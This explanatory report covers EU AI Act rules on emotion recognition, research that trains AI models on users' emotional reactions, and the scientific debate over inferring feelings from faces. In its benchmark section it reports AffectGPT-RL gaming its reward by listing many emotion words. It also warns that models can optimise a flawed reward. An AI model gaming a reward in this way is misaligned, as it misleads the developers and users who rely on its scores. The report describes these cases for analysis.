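# Emotion recognition law and the training of AI on users' emotions

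## What is emotion-based training, and what counts as emotion recognition in law?

Emotion-based training, also called affect-based training in research papers, changes an AI model's behaviour using a signal derived from people's emotional reactions. For example, when a user frowns at a confusing answer or laughs at a good one, software turns the reaction into a score, and the developer uses the score to make some answers more likely and others less. An emotion recogniser is the component that turns a face, a voice, a bodily signal or a piece of writing into an emotion label or score. Emotional data means the recordings and texts, together with their labels and scores.

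A recogniser works from expressed emotion, which is what an observer could read in someone's face, voice or words. This may differ from felt emotion, which is what the person experiences, and scientists dispute how reliably anyone can infer felt emotion from outward signs. That dispute is one reason the European Union restricts the technology.

The question has become practical because many people now talk to AI assistants aloud and on camera, so developers receive users' reactions through ordinary use. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) describes emotion-sensing software spreading through vehicles, home appliances and dialogue agents.

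### Training with rewards

A language model writes an answer one word at a time, assigning probabilities to possible next words and picking one. Its initial training on large quantities of text makes it good at continuing text in general. Reward-based training comes later and pushes the model towards answers of a particular kind. The model produces several answers to the same request, and each answer receives a number called a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical settings that determine its output) to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

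Suppose two answers to a question about a refused insurance claim earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, so each is 0.3 away from the average of 0.5. In a simple version of the method, the algorithm makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, both in proportion to that 0.3 difference. One adjustment has almost no effect, but over a great many requests the adjustments add up and change how the model responds, for example by making its answers shorter or warmer.

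In symbols, the developer looks for the parameters θ that maximise the average reward, J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], where x is a request, y is an answer from the model with those parameters, and r is the reward. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, since training on the reward alone can produce odd answers that score well but are useless. Apart from that penalty, r is the algorithm's only information about what a good answer is, so the model learns to give answers that score well on r even if r measures the wrong thing.

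The reward often starts with people who rate or compare answers. Nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, so the developer trains a reward model, which learns to score another model's outputs as the human raters would. Ratings are deliberate, but people also give implicit feedback, which is information about how well a system did that they don't intend to give, such as a frown. Emotion-based training uses such reactions in place of ratings or alongside them. This appeals to developers because many users never press a thumbs-up button, whereas a camera can record a reaction to every reply. It also creates a legal problem, because users whose reactions are recorded may not have chosen to send any feedback, as they would by pressing a button.

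### Three activities that people confuse

Training an emotion recogniser is one activity, and it doesn't require an assistant. In comments to the Dutch data protection authority, EPIC, an American privacy organisation, describes how such software works. The software takes a source such as video or audio and extracts features from it, such as eyebrow position or how wide the eyes are. It then compares those features with a dataset of similar features already labelled with emotions, and outputs the label that fits. The people in that dataset may be actors or volunteers who never encounter the eventual product.

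Training another model on the recogniser's output is emotion-based training as defined above. One user's detected irritation changes the trained model's parameters and so, very slightly, the answers that other users receive. This effect continues after the conversation ends and can remain even after the recording is deleted.

Adapting a live conversation is a separate case because it doesn't change the model's parameters. For example, when the recogniser labels a caller as angry, the assistant might apologise, slow down or hand the caller to a human. After the call, only what the company has chosen to store remains.

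The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of guidance on the EU AI Act, includes an example of live adaptation, in which a call-centre system analyses customers' voices, partly to decide when an angry caller should go to a human agent. Another example is a system that tracks video-game players' posture, faces and gaze, and infers excitement or frustration to find the parts of the game that need work. This is much closer to emotion-based training, although it is unclear from the example whether designers or an algorithm would make the changes. The Commission classes both systems as high-risk under the Act, so the law permits them but imposes requirements on data, testing, documentation and human oversight.

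The same recording can be used for all three activities. A company could therefore truthfully say that its assistant does not adjust to callers' moods, and still train next year's model on those moods.

### From capture to release

The process has five stages. During capture, a camera, microphone or keyboard records the person. During inference, the recogniser converts the recording into a label or score. During storage, the recording, the score or both are saved. During training, the developer uses the stored scores to change the model. At release, users receive the changed model.

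Different laws apply at different stages of this process. European data protection law applies from capture onwards, for as long as the material remains personal data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that data protection law governs personal data processed in connection with the Act. Some American statutes focus on the collection and storage of biometric information.

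The AI Act mainly regulates products and their use. It places duties on providers, which develop a system and place it on the market or put it into service, and on deployers, which use it professionally. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system is placed on the market or put into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exclusion as covering everything before deployment, including the post-training that improves a base model. A recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) on artificialintelligenceact.eu supports that reading for product development. According to the recital, the exclusion is meant to protect innovation and scientific freedom.

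An assistant that learns from its own users does not fit this sequence well. When a user frowns, the assistant is already on the market and the recogniser is already running. The training that follows is pre-release only for the next version. Whether a regulator treats the process as development or use will depend on which stage it examines.

### Four cases

The examples that follow involve an assistant that answers questions by voice, video and text. After each reply, a recogniser scores the person's reaction from −1 (strong displeasure) to +1 (strong pleasure), and the developer uses the scores as rewards in the next round of training. The software stays much the same across the examples, but the people and the signals change.

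Case A involves consumers on camera and microphone. A man at home asks the assistant to explain his tax return. He frowns at the second step, and his voice brightens at the fourth. The recogniser scores both moments, and the scores go into the training data with those of many other customers. The nearest official parallel is the Commission's video-game example.

**Case B: an employer's staff.** An insurance company licenses the assistant for its claims handlers, who consult it throughout the day with their webcams on. The developer is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. The recogniser reads the handlers' reactions to the assistant, even if nobody at the insurer sees a score. A handler who dislikes this can't close the app as freely as a consumer can, and the EU has banned most emotion inference at work for reasons like this.

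**Case C: paid raters.** The developer hires people to talk to an unreleased version in a studio or over a video link. The raters know about the camera and its purpose, and the developer doesn't use the public's reactions. This may well count as development before release, but the raters are also working. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "workplace" to include any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for an organisation, whether as employees, contractors, trainees or volunteers.

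**Case D: consumers in text only.** A woman types her questions, and after one reply she writes that this is the third wrong answer in a row. A text classifier labels the message as frustrated and gives the reply a low score. The system uses no camera or microphone and records nothing about how she types.

### The definition in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, defines an emotion recognition system at point 39 as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer the "emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. "Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings. The July 2026 amendment revised other parts of Article 3 but did not change this definition.

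Each element matters for training. The Commission has explained most of them, but its explanations do not bind the courts, and the 2026 texts on high-risk systems are consultation drafts.

*Purpose.* Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A stand-alone recogniser has hardly any purpose besides reading emotions, but a general assistant has many. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will include them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use that the rest of the presentation promotes. The developer in Case A would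 therefore gain little by disclaiming emotion recognition if its technical documentation described a reward computed from customers' faces.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis of the workplace ban, finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also infers how participants feel. For the high-risk class, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) partly answer the question. They say that language-based AI companions are not high-risk as such, but that a companion could become so if its provider intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls.

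The legal definition of emotion recognition covers both identifying and inferring emotions. The Commission takes identification to mean matching a voice or facial expression directly against an emotion already programmed into the system, and inference to mean deducing the emotion by analysis, including by machine learning. A recogniser trained on labelled examples falls under inference.

*Emotions or intentions.* Recital 18, which ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* reproduces in full, lists happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, shame, contempt, satisfaction and amusement. The list is open-ended, and the Commission adds that a provider cannot avoid it by calling anger an "angry attitude". For training, the important entry is satisfaction, because a developer who wants to know whether an answer pleased the user is looking for that emotion,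 whatever the score is named in the code.

The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a camera that detects a drowsy driver is not an emotion recognition system. It also excludes the detection of obvious expressions and gestures, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. In the Commission's examples, counting how often a broadcaster's presenters smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that a person is happy is.

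A developer who drops emotion labels and instead gives the model one point per smile has only a weak argument for being treated like the broadcaster. The broadcaster needs only the number of smiles, but the developer wants them because they suggest amusement or satisfaction, and the exclusion no longer applies once expressions are used to infer emotions. The Commission's examples do not settle the harder case of a system that converts raw video into a reward with no identifiable smile or label in between.

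The term "intentions" is even vaguer. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act never explains it, and that every example in Recital 18 is an emotion. The Forum also finds it unclear how the Act treats moods, though the Commission's later examples include a watch that monitors its wearer's mood and a system that screens a concert audience for rising aggression.

The Future of Privacy Forum takes "natural persons" in the definition to cover individuals but not groups. In the concert example, the organisers want to know the mood of a section of the stadium, but the Commission still includes the system because it reads individual people to work that out. By the same reasoning, averaging rewards over a million users would not take Case A outside the definition, since each reward is based on one person's face or voice.

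The Act defines *biometric data* as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This covers data from faces, voices, gait and heartbeats. The Commission also treats inferring emotion from how a person types as biometric, but not analysing the text they write. Its example of text analysis concerns the tone of an article rather than a customer's complaint to a chatbot, but its reasoning would apply to both. Case D therefore appears to fall outside the definition, though it would meet it if the developer began to measure how hard or how fast the woman struck the keys.

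The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, defines biometric data more narrowly, as data that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The Commission says the AI Act dropped this condition on purpose, and specifies in its call-centre example that it makes no difference whether the system is meant to identify the customer. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under Recital 14 of the Act, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's concept. If a court agreed, a camera that read the man's frown in Case A without being able to identify him might fall outside the Act's definition. The Commission's reading fits the wording of Article 3 better, and for now it is the safer one for a developer to assume.

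## How are emotional reactions turned into a training signal?

Reward-based training needs numbers, and developers can get them from emotional reactions in two ways. In the first, an emotion recogniser labels a person's facial expression, and a fixed table converts the label into a reward, such as +1 for happy and −1 for angry. In the second, developers record people's reactions to events whose value the developers already know, and train software to predict the value from the reaction. A system built the second way may contain no labels for emotions such as happiness or anger, which could decide whether it meets the EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition.

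### Early work on faces

Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, based their task on prosthetic arms, which need a suitable grip for each object. In their simulation, a program chose a grip and then moved towards an object on the screen. The user had a single button to signal disapproval, and pressing it gave the program a reward of −5 and sent it back to the start.

A webcam filmed the user throughout. Software located 68 points on the user's face and kept the 23 around the eyebrows and mouth. The program used the positions of those points to learn a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. If a certain mouth shape tended to precede a button press, the program learned to predict a penalty whenever it detected that shape, and could change its grip before the user pressed the button.

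The hardest test used a new object in every round, so the program couldn't memorise which grip suited which object. Over 15 rounds, the user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times with face valuing and 623.6 times without it. The program had learned to cycle through the grips until the user's face showed approval. In the simplest version of the task, with only two grips, the button alone worked better.

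These results come from one well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to show pleasure or displeasure through simple, repeatable expressions. They are weak evidence about the expressions people make unprompted. The method maps facial points directly to expected reward without labelling any emotion, which makes it very close to the unsettled case of a system that turns raw video directly into a reward.

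In a much larger experiment at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 taught a program to play a version of Super Mario. They pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones while a camera filmed their faces. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the program, but only the key presses did, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult outside a laboratory. Some visitors saw a leaderboard that ranked them against their family or friends.

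Afterwards the researchers cut a two-second clip around each key press, about 207,000 clips in total, and trained a neural network to tell from the visitor's face which key they had pressed. Its accuracy ranged from 62% to 79% across the four groups, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Accuracy was highest for visitors who competed on a leaderboard and believed that their faces counted as well as the keys, since both conditions made people more expressive. It was lowest for visitors who had neither the leaderboard nor that belief.

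The researchers then replayed the recorded games with the network's guess in place of each key press. For three of the groups, the game-playing program learned only a little better than it did from random feedback. For the most expressive group, it reached a score of around 10, compared with around 20 with the real key presses in the same plus-or-minus form. The network's output was approval or disapproval, so this method has no emotion label either.

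If the same pattern holds for AI assistants, Case C should yield a better signal than Case A. Paid raters know about the camera and can exaggerate their expressions for it, while a man puzzling over his tax return has no reason to. The raters' exaggerated expressions would be a poor guide to customers' expressions.

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-stage method for learning a task from people's reactions. In the first stage, 17 participants watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care. They knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions for research, not that they were teaching anything.

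Since the researchers knew the reward at every moment, they could train a neural network to predict it from the participants' faces. Software measured head movements and small units of facial movement. The network's input covered a period before and after each event, because people often react late and sometimes in anticipation. The network output a probability for each of the three rewards.

Cui and colleagues had a practical reason for avoiding emotion labels. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and a program will learn different things depending on which meaning it assumes. An earlier system they describe used an off-the-shelf expression classifier and a fixed table from emotions to rewards, which nobody had tuned to the task. One version of the EMPATHIC network also learned to detect seven gestures, including smiles, nods and eye-rolls. It outperformed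 the version without them, though both beat chance. The gesture version would be more open to legal dispute, because it detects recognisable expressions in the process of working out the reward.

In the second stage, ten new people watched a taxi that learned from their reactions, using them to revise its estimate of which objects were valuable. For nine of the ten, the taxi earned more than one driving at random. For seven, it ended the session favouring a ranking of the objects that leads to the best possible driving. Because the network's input is only the face, and not the taxi's map, the researchers could also apply it to a different task, in which earlier participants had watched a robot sort rubbish. They used it to rank eight of the robot's runs by how positive people's reactions looked. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

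The signal is weaker than one might infer from these figures. Six of the researchers tried the same task as the network, watching participants' faces beside a version of the game with the objects disguised, and only one of them ranked the objects significantly better than chance. The participants also had nothing to do except watch, whereas someone using an assistant at home may be frowning at something else, such as the television.

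### Simulated users

Training a language model takes far more feedback than 17 people can give, so two recent projects simulated users instead. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese technology company Tencent, trained a model to give emotional support. A second language model played a user with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, this second model reasoned about how such a user would feel, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the user's next message. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns.

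The reward for the whole conversation is r = e/100, where e is the simulated user's emotion score at the end. The amount by which the score changed does not affect the reward. A conversation that raised the score from 20 to 60 would earn 0.6, while one that raised it from 70 to 75 would earn 0.75, despite the smaller improvement.

Training raised the model's score on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 79.9 of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. That result came from the best of several versions, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply. The same training without the written reasoning reached 61.7. But the benchmark simulates users the same way the training does, by default with the same language model, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well with that particular simulator. On simulated everyday chat, which was not part of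 the training, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1. Wang and colleagues do report that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships.

RLVER's emotion score is completely explicit. The training nevertheless uses no human reactions, so it appears to fall outside the AI Act's definition.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, also used a simulator, but for a system that completes tasks, such as finding and booking a place that meets the user's requirements. Their system, LUSTER, generates several candidate replies at the same point in a conversation. For each candidate, the simulator writes the user's next message and gives it one of seven labels: neutral, fearful, dissatisfied, apologetic, abusive, excited or satisfied. A fixed rule converts the labels into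 +1 for a positive emotion, 0 for neutral and −1 for a negative one. The system then compares each candidate with the others:

emotion advantage = (m − μ) / σ

Here m is the candidate's score, μ is the average score of all the candidates, and σ is the standard deviation of those scores, which measures how spread out they are.

Suppose four candidate replies score +1, 0, 0 and −1. The average is 0. The squared distances from the average are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, and the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71. Dividing each score by this number gives about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first reply more likely and the last one less likely, and this signal has no effect on the middle two.

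A user whose booking has fallen through may be annoyed whatever the system replies, and comparing replies to the same message removes much of the effect of that mood. The value of a reaction therefore depends on the other reactions in its group. If the four candidates score 0, 0, 0 and −1, each neutral reaction becomes about +0.58. If they score +1, +1, +1 and 0, the neutral reaction becomes about −1.73, the same penalty that the negative reaction receives in the first group. When all four candidates produce the same score, σ is zero and the system discards the group, because it contains no information about which reply was better.

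Feng and colleagues combined this signal with a reward for completing the task. The share of successful simulated conversations rose from 54.4% to 58.0% with both rewards, but fell to 49.0% with the emotional reward alone. Real people took part only in the evaluation. They rated their mood at 4.22 out of 5 on average after talking to LUSTER, compared with 4.05 for a version without the emotional components. They also typed much shorter requests than the simulated users the system had trained on.

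LUSTER still uses emotion labels after training. Before each reply, it predicts the user's emotion from the conversation and chooses an emotional tone for its answer. A commercial version would therefore label real customers' emotions, though only from their words, as in Case D.

### Real users' messages, cursors and eyes

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. They treated each user's next message as possible feedback on the answer before it. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, about 82% expressed no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

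A language model sorted the messages into five grades: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The complaint in Case D would probably fall into one of the two lowest grades. A relevant follow-up question could count as positive engagement, on the assumption that people who ask for more are interested. After discarding the messages that remained ambiguous, the researchers had about 186,000 graded answers.

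Users' displeasure is sometimes a bad guide, for example when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request and the user complains. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such complaints and corrected 572 of them. This number is tiny beside 186,000, but the correction had a large effect. The smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal to an unsafe answer in 90.4% of test cases with the correction, and in 28.5% without it.

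The reward model estimates the grade that a new answer would receive, from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. It estimates the probabilities that the grade will be above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the reward is 1 plus their sum. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, which is between error correction (2) and positive engagement (3).

To test the reward model, the researchers had a language model write eight answers to each request and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. The language model's average score across six benchmarks, including mathematics and writing, rose from 58.1 to 62.6. The average barely changed when they trained the language model on answers prepared in advance instead.

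WildReward's grades describe satisfaction with an answer rather than anger or joy. This wording alone would give a developer little protection, because the AI Act counts satisfaction as an emotion. The developer's stronger argument, as in Case D, is that the system reads only text.

Many users never comment on an answer. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, looked for a signal in how people read. They recruited 59 online workers, who consented to the recording, and collected 1,336 chatbot conversations. About ten times a second, the software recorded the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the person was looking. The workers also rated the answers or chose between them, so the researchers could check the behaviour against stated preferences.

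A reward model given only the text picked the preferred answer of a pair about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the reading behaviour raised this to 64%. Mouse data contributed more than gaze data, partly because people have to scroll through a long answer to read it, while gaze was more useful for short answers. Chang and colleagues then trained eight language models on the predicted preferences, and the answers improved nearly three times as much as with the text-only reward model.

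The output here is a preference between answers, with no emotion label. Chang and colleagues expect future assistants to use facial expressions and hand gestures too. If a developer did this, a regulator could reasonably ask whether predicting from someone's face which answer they liked amounts to inferring their satisfaction.

### Brain signals

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce an electrical response called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm to pick up an object and place it elsewhere without hitting obstacles. A neural network takes two seconds of brain activity and estimates the probability p that the person has just seen an error. The reward is 1 − p, so a 0.8 probability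 of error gives a reward of 0.2. The researchers added this to rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain-based signal, 54% with a detailed reward designed by hand, and none with only the ordinary rewards and penalties. Kim and colleagues call the brain-based and hand-designed results comparable, which seems generous given the 15-percentage-point gap, although results varied widely between runs.

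The brain signals used to train this arm came from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot. The researchers replayed the signals as if they were live. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a program can learn from a noisy error signal than that a person could train a robot by watching it.

The network outputs the probability that someone perceived an error, which the system does not label as an emotion. Brain activity is a physiological characteristic, so the data could well be biometric under the AI Act. Noticing a mistake is less clearly an emotion, though the open-ended list in Recital 18 could include it.

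### What a company has documented

None of these experiments trained a commercial assistant on its customers' faces or voices. The closest documented practice is at Meta, which has trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot on the heart emojis that users attach to replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call these "Love Reactions" and say they chose them over other signals because they are easy to interpret, plentiful at Meta's scale (though only about 0.1% of replies receive one), and associated with loyalty. New users whose first-day rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

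The team trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply will receive a heart. They built a dataset of one million replies and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough examples of them to learn from. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta observed when it tested those versions on users.

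Meta then trained three chatbots with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3). It assigned users to the chatbots at random, and each chatbot answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the 0.1 weight and by 28% with the 0.3 weight, with some loss of helpfulness. Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The tests establish that Meta trained chatbots on users' reactions and gave them to the public for a time, but not that it made any of them its standard product.

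Han and colleagues call the hearts implicit feedback, but a user gives one deliberately, by holding a finger on the reply and choosing the emoji. The user supplies the label, and no software infers an emotion. The method would also work with other signals, and those they list include whether the user returns the next day and the sentiment of the user's next message. If Meta used message sentiment as the signal, its method would become Case D.

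## Can a machine tell what people feel?

Software can often label an expression as a human observer would, and it can detect that one answer draws more frowns than another. It is much worse at telling what a particular person feels at a given moment. Better cameras and larger models only partly solve this problem, because people express the same emotion in different ways, and similar behavior may come from different emotions.

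### The dispute over faces

The basic-emotion view, held by the American psychologist Paul Ekman and his successors, is that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a typical facial expression, or prototype. In anger, for example, the brows draw together, the eyes widen and the lips tighten. Recent versions of the view propose expressions for about 20 emotions. Its supporters don't expect an angry person to make the full angry face every time. They attribute the variation to influences separate from the emotion, such as social rules about what to display, self-control and differences in facial muscles, according to *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*.

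Much of the early evidence that facial expressions are universal came from matching tests, in which people look at photographs of posed faces and pick a word for each from a list. Westerners pick the expected word about 85% of the time, according to Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist and prominent critic of that view, but she argues that small changes to the test make the evidence disappear. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* recounts other critics' complaint that the early studies sampled too few cultures.

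The two camps may disagree less than they think. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a review on an internet forum, describes a thought experiment in which people sort a stack of face photographs without instructions. If they don't make six piles, that is good evidence that they lack the six English emotion concepts but poor evidence against Ekman, because faces could still follow a universal statistical pattern that nobody thinks to sort by.

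In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined the popular belief that a face reveals an emotion, rather than theories of emotion. They assessed reliability, which is how often people make the expected face when they have the emotion, and specificity, which is how rarely they make it when they don't. They also asked whether the results hold in different situations and cultures. They counted rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

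The main figures come from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, that covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes. The rate ranged from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion, so none reached even the moderate band. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and that of the expression averaged 0.31.

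Specificity was harder to judge because most studies never reported how often the face appeared without the emotion, so Barrett and colleagues describe individual cases where the link between face and emotion failed. Many psychologists regard the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters in one study smiled this way, and 25 of 119 in another. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the evidence is limited in reliability and generalisability and lacks specificity, and EU lawmakers repeat all three criticisms in Recital 44 of the AI Act.

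Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, the psychologists who conducted that meta-analysis, published a fuller version in 2021. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* found that people showed the complete predicted face in about 13% of emotional episodes. Counting partial expressions raised this to 23%. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and of the expression was 0.30. The psychologists concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted faces.

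*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published reply, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It reports that the association between emotions and the predicted facial signals is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and exceeds 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. It also disputes the exclusion of some studies, including studies of amusement that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out of their main analysis of happiness, and predicts that the effects would be larger if those studies were included.

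Both readings are defensible because supporting a theory and diagnosing an individual require different strengths of evidence. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a psychological theory and means that faces carry information about emotion. But it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in intensity (0.30 squared), far too little to diagnose an individual. *Faking It Isn't Making It* reports that researchers generally agree on a similar middle position: people smile more often when happy than when not, but the relationship is weak and variable.

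The basic-emotion camp also argues that imprecise measurement lowers any correlation. Scientists have no objective test for anger or joy, so they usually ask people what they feel. Some people can't put their feelings into words, and others don't notice them. The true correlation between faces and feelings may therefore be higher than 0.30, though nobody can say by how much.

Recent brain research gives a reason to doubt that better measurement would close the whole gap. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of new research, including a synthesis of 49 neuroscience articles. The synthesis suggests that experience and expression are at least partly separable, and that control systems at the front of the brain regulate how much of a feeling shows on the face. Nikolic and colleagues conclude that expressions are not a direct readout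 of an internal state. In Case B, a claims handler who knows that the employer supplied the webcam has an obvious motive to control what their face shows.

### What large samples add

Cowen, Keltner and their colleagues used far more data in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020). They trained a neural network to label expressions and ran it on videos from 144 countries. A second network identified the context, such as a wedding or a sporting event.

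*Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes two rounds of this experiment, each with three million videos. In the first round, the second network used both the picture and the text to identify the context. In the second round, it used only titles and descriptions, so the faces could not influence how it identified the context. Sixteen expressions had distinct associations with contexts, and 12 world regions shared about 70% of those associations. For example, the expression that people associate with awe appeared more often in videos of fireworks, and the one they associate with amusement appeared more often in videos of practical jokes.

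This is strong evidence that expressions are not arbitrary local customs, but it doesn't show what the people in the videos felt, because nobody asked them. In Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, Cowen agrees that the team cannot tell what someone feels from facial movements. Barrett objects in the same article that the network may have learned its human raters' beliefs. The raters were all English speakers in India, and they chose from emotion words such as "anger" rather than descriptions such as "scowl".

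In a later experiment, reported in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers collected 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and asked participants what they experienced. The faces predicted at least 12 dimensions of experience, despite what the researchers call massive individual differences. This is better evidence for emotion recognition than the six-million-video study because it connects faces to reported feelings. It also suggests that the six classic prototypes are a poor summary of what faces can convey. But predicting a dimension better than chance across tens of thousands of reactions is much easier than reading one reaction correctly.

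Posed expressions make the task look easier than it is. Barrett and colleagues compared two studies in which people from seven countries posed the faces they believed they made when feeling each emotion. The poses for anger, fear and surprise matched the expected faces moderately to strongly. Yet Durán and Fernández-Dols found that the link between an emotion and its predicted face was weakest for surprise. A recogniser trained on posed faces may learn how people think surprise looks.

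### What benchmark scores measure

Multimodal language models, which accept images and sound as well as text, have become a common tool for emotion recognition. In *MME-Emotion*, a benchmark from August 2025, every model scored below 40% on recognition, and the best reached only about 30% on fine-grained sentiment and on people's intentions. General models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are an early baseline.

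Specialised systems did better. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) reports results for one of them, Emotion-LLaMA, on a standard set of clips with seven categories. In its better result, the system classified 77% of clips correctly, but its accuracy ranged from 93% in the best category to 3% in the worst. If each category counts equally, the average falls to 64%. A system with high overall accuracy could therefore be of little use to a developer who mainly wants to detect a rare reaction.

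The newer AffectGPT-RL can name any emotion rather than choosing from a fixed list, and it set a record on a collection of 12,799 test samples. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the system with rewards for matching labels that people had given to 1,000 clips. It began to list long strings of emotion words, because each extra guess raised the chance of a match and synonyms were not penalized. A penalty for length stopped this, and the score barely moved, from 68.4 to about 68, so the long lists had earned reward without reading the person on screen any better.

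All these scores measure how closely software matches labels, which usually come from people watching a recording. Suppose observers' labels agree with the reports of the people recorded 60% of the time. A recogniser that copied the observers perfectly would score 100% on the benchmark but still disagree with the people recorded in 40% of cases. Barrett and colleagues note that scientists' experiments have the same weakness, because what researchers call accuracy is often agreement between human judges.

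Some emotion datasets contain no real feelings to check the labels against. MELD, a widely used one, consists of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, in which actors perform a script. In *MELT* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o relabel MELD using what the model had learned about the series in training. Recognisers trained on the new labels generalised better to other collections of emotional speech. The new labels may well be more consistent, but they are further removed from anyone's experience, because the model is imitating how viewers would judge a character's feelings. Developers have a practical reason to label data this way. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the scarcity of labelled emotional data among the field's main problems, along with the difficulty of seeing how a model reached its interpretation.

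A multimodal assistant has one advantage over the face-reading software that Barrett and colleagues criticised. It has a record of what it has just told the user, and often of what the user says next. A frown followed by "wait, let me read that again" is easier to interpret than a frown alone. How much this helps depends on how well the model combines these signals, and the models tested in *MME-Emotion* did so badly. The only convincing test would compare the assistant's readings with users' own reports.

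### Voices, bodies and typed words

It is easier to tell from a voice that someone is agitated than whether the agitation is pleasant. People speak louder and faster both when they are delighted and when they are furious, which is a problem for a developer whose training reward depends on how pleased or displeased the user is. The speaker's words usually help distinguish the two, but a system that uses them is relying partly on text. In *MME-Emotion*, several models that used only pictures and text competed well with those that also processed sound.

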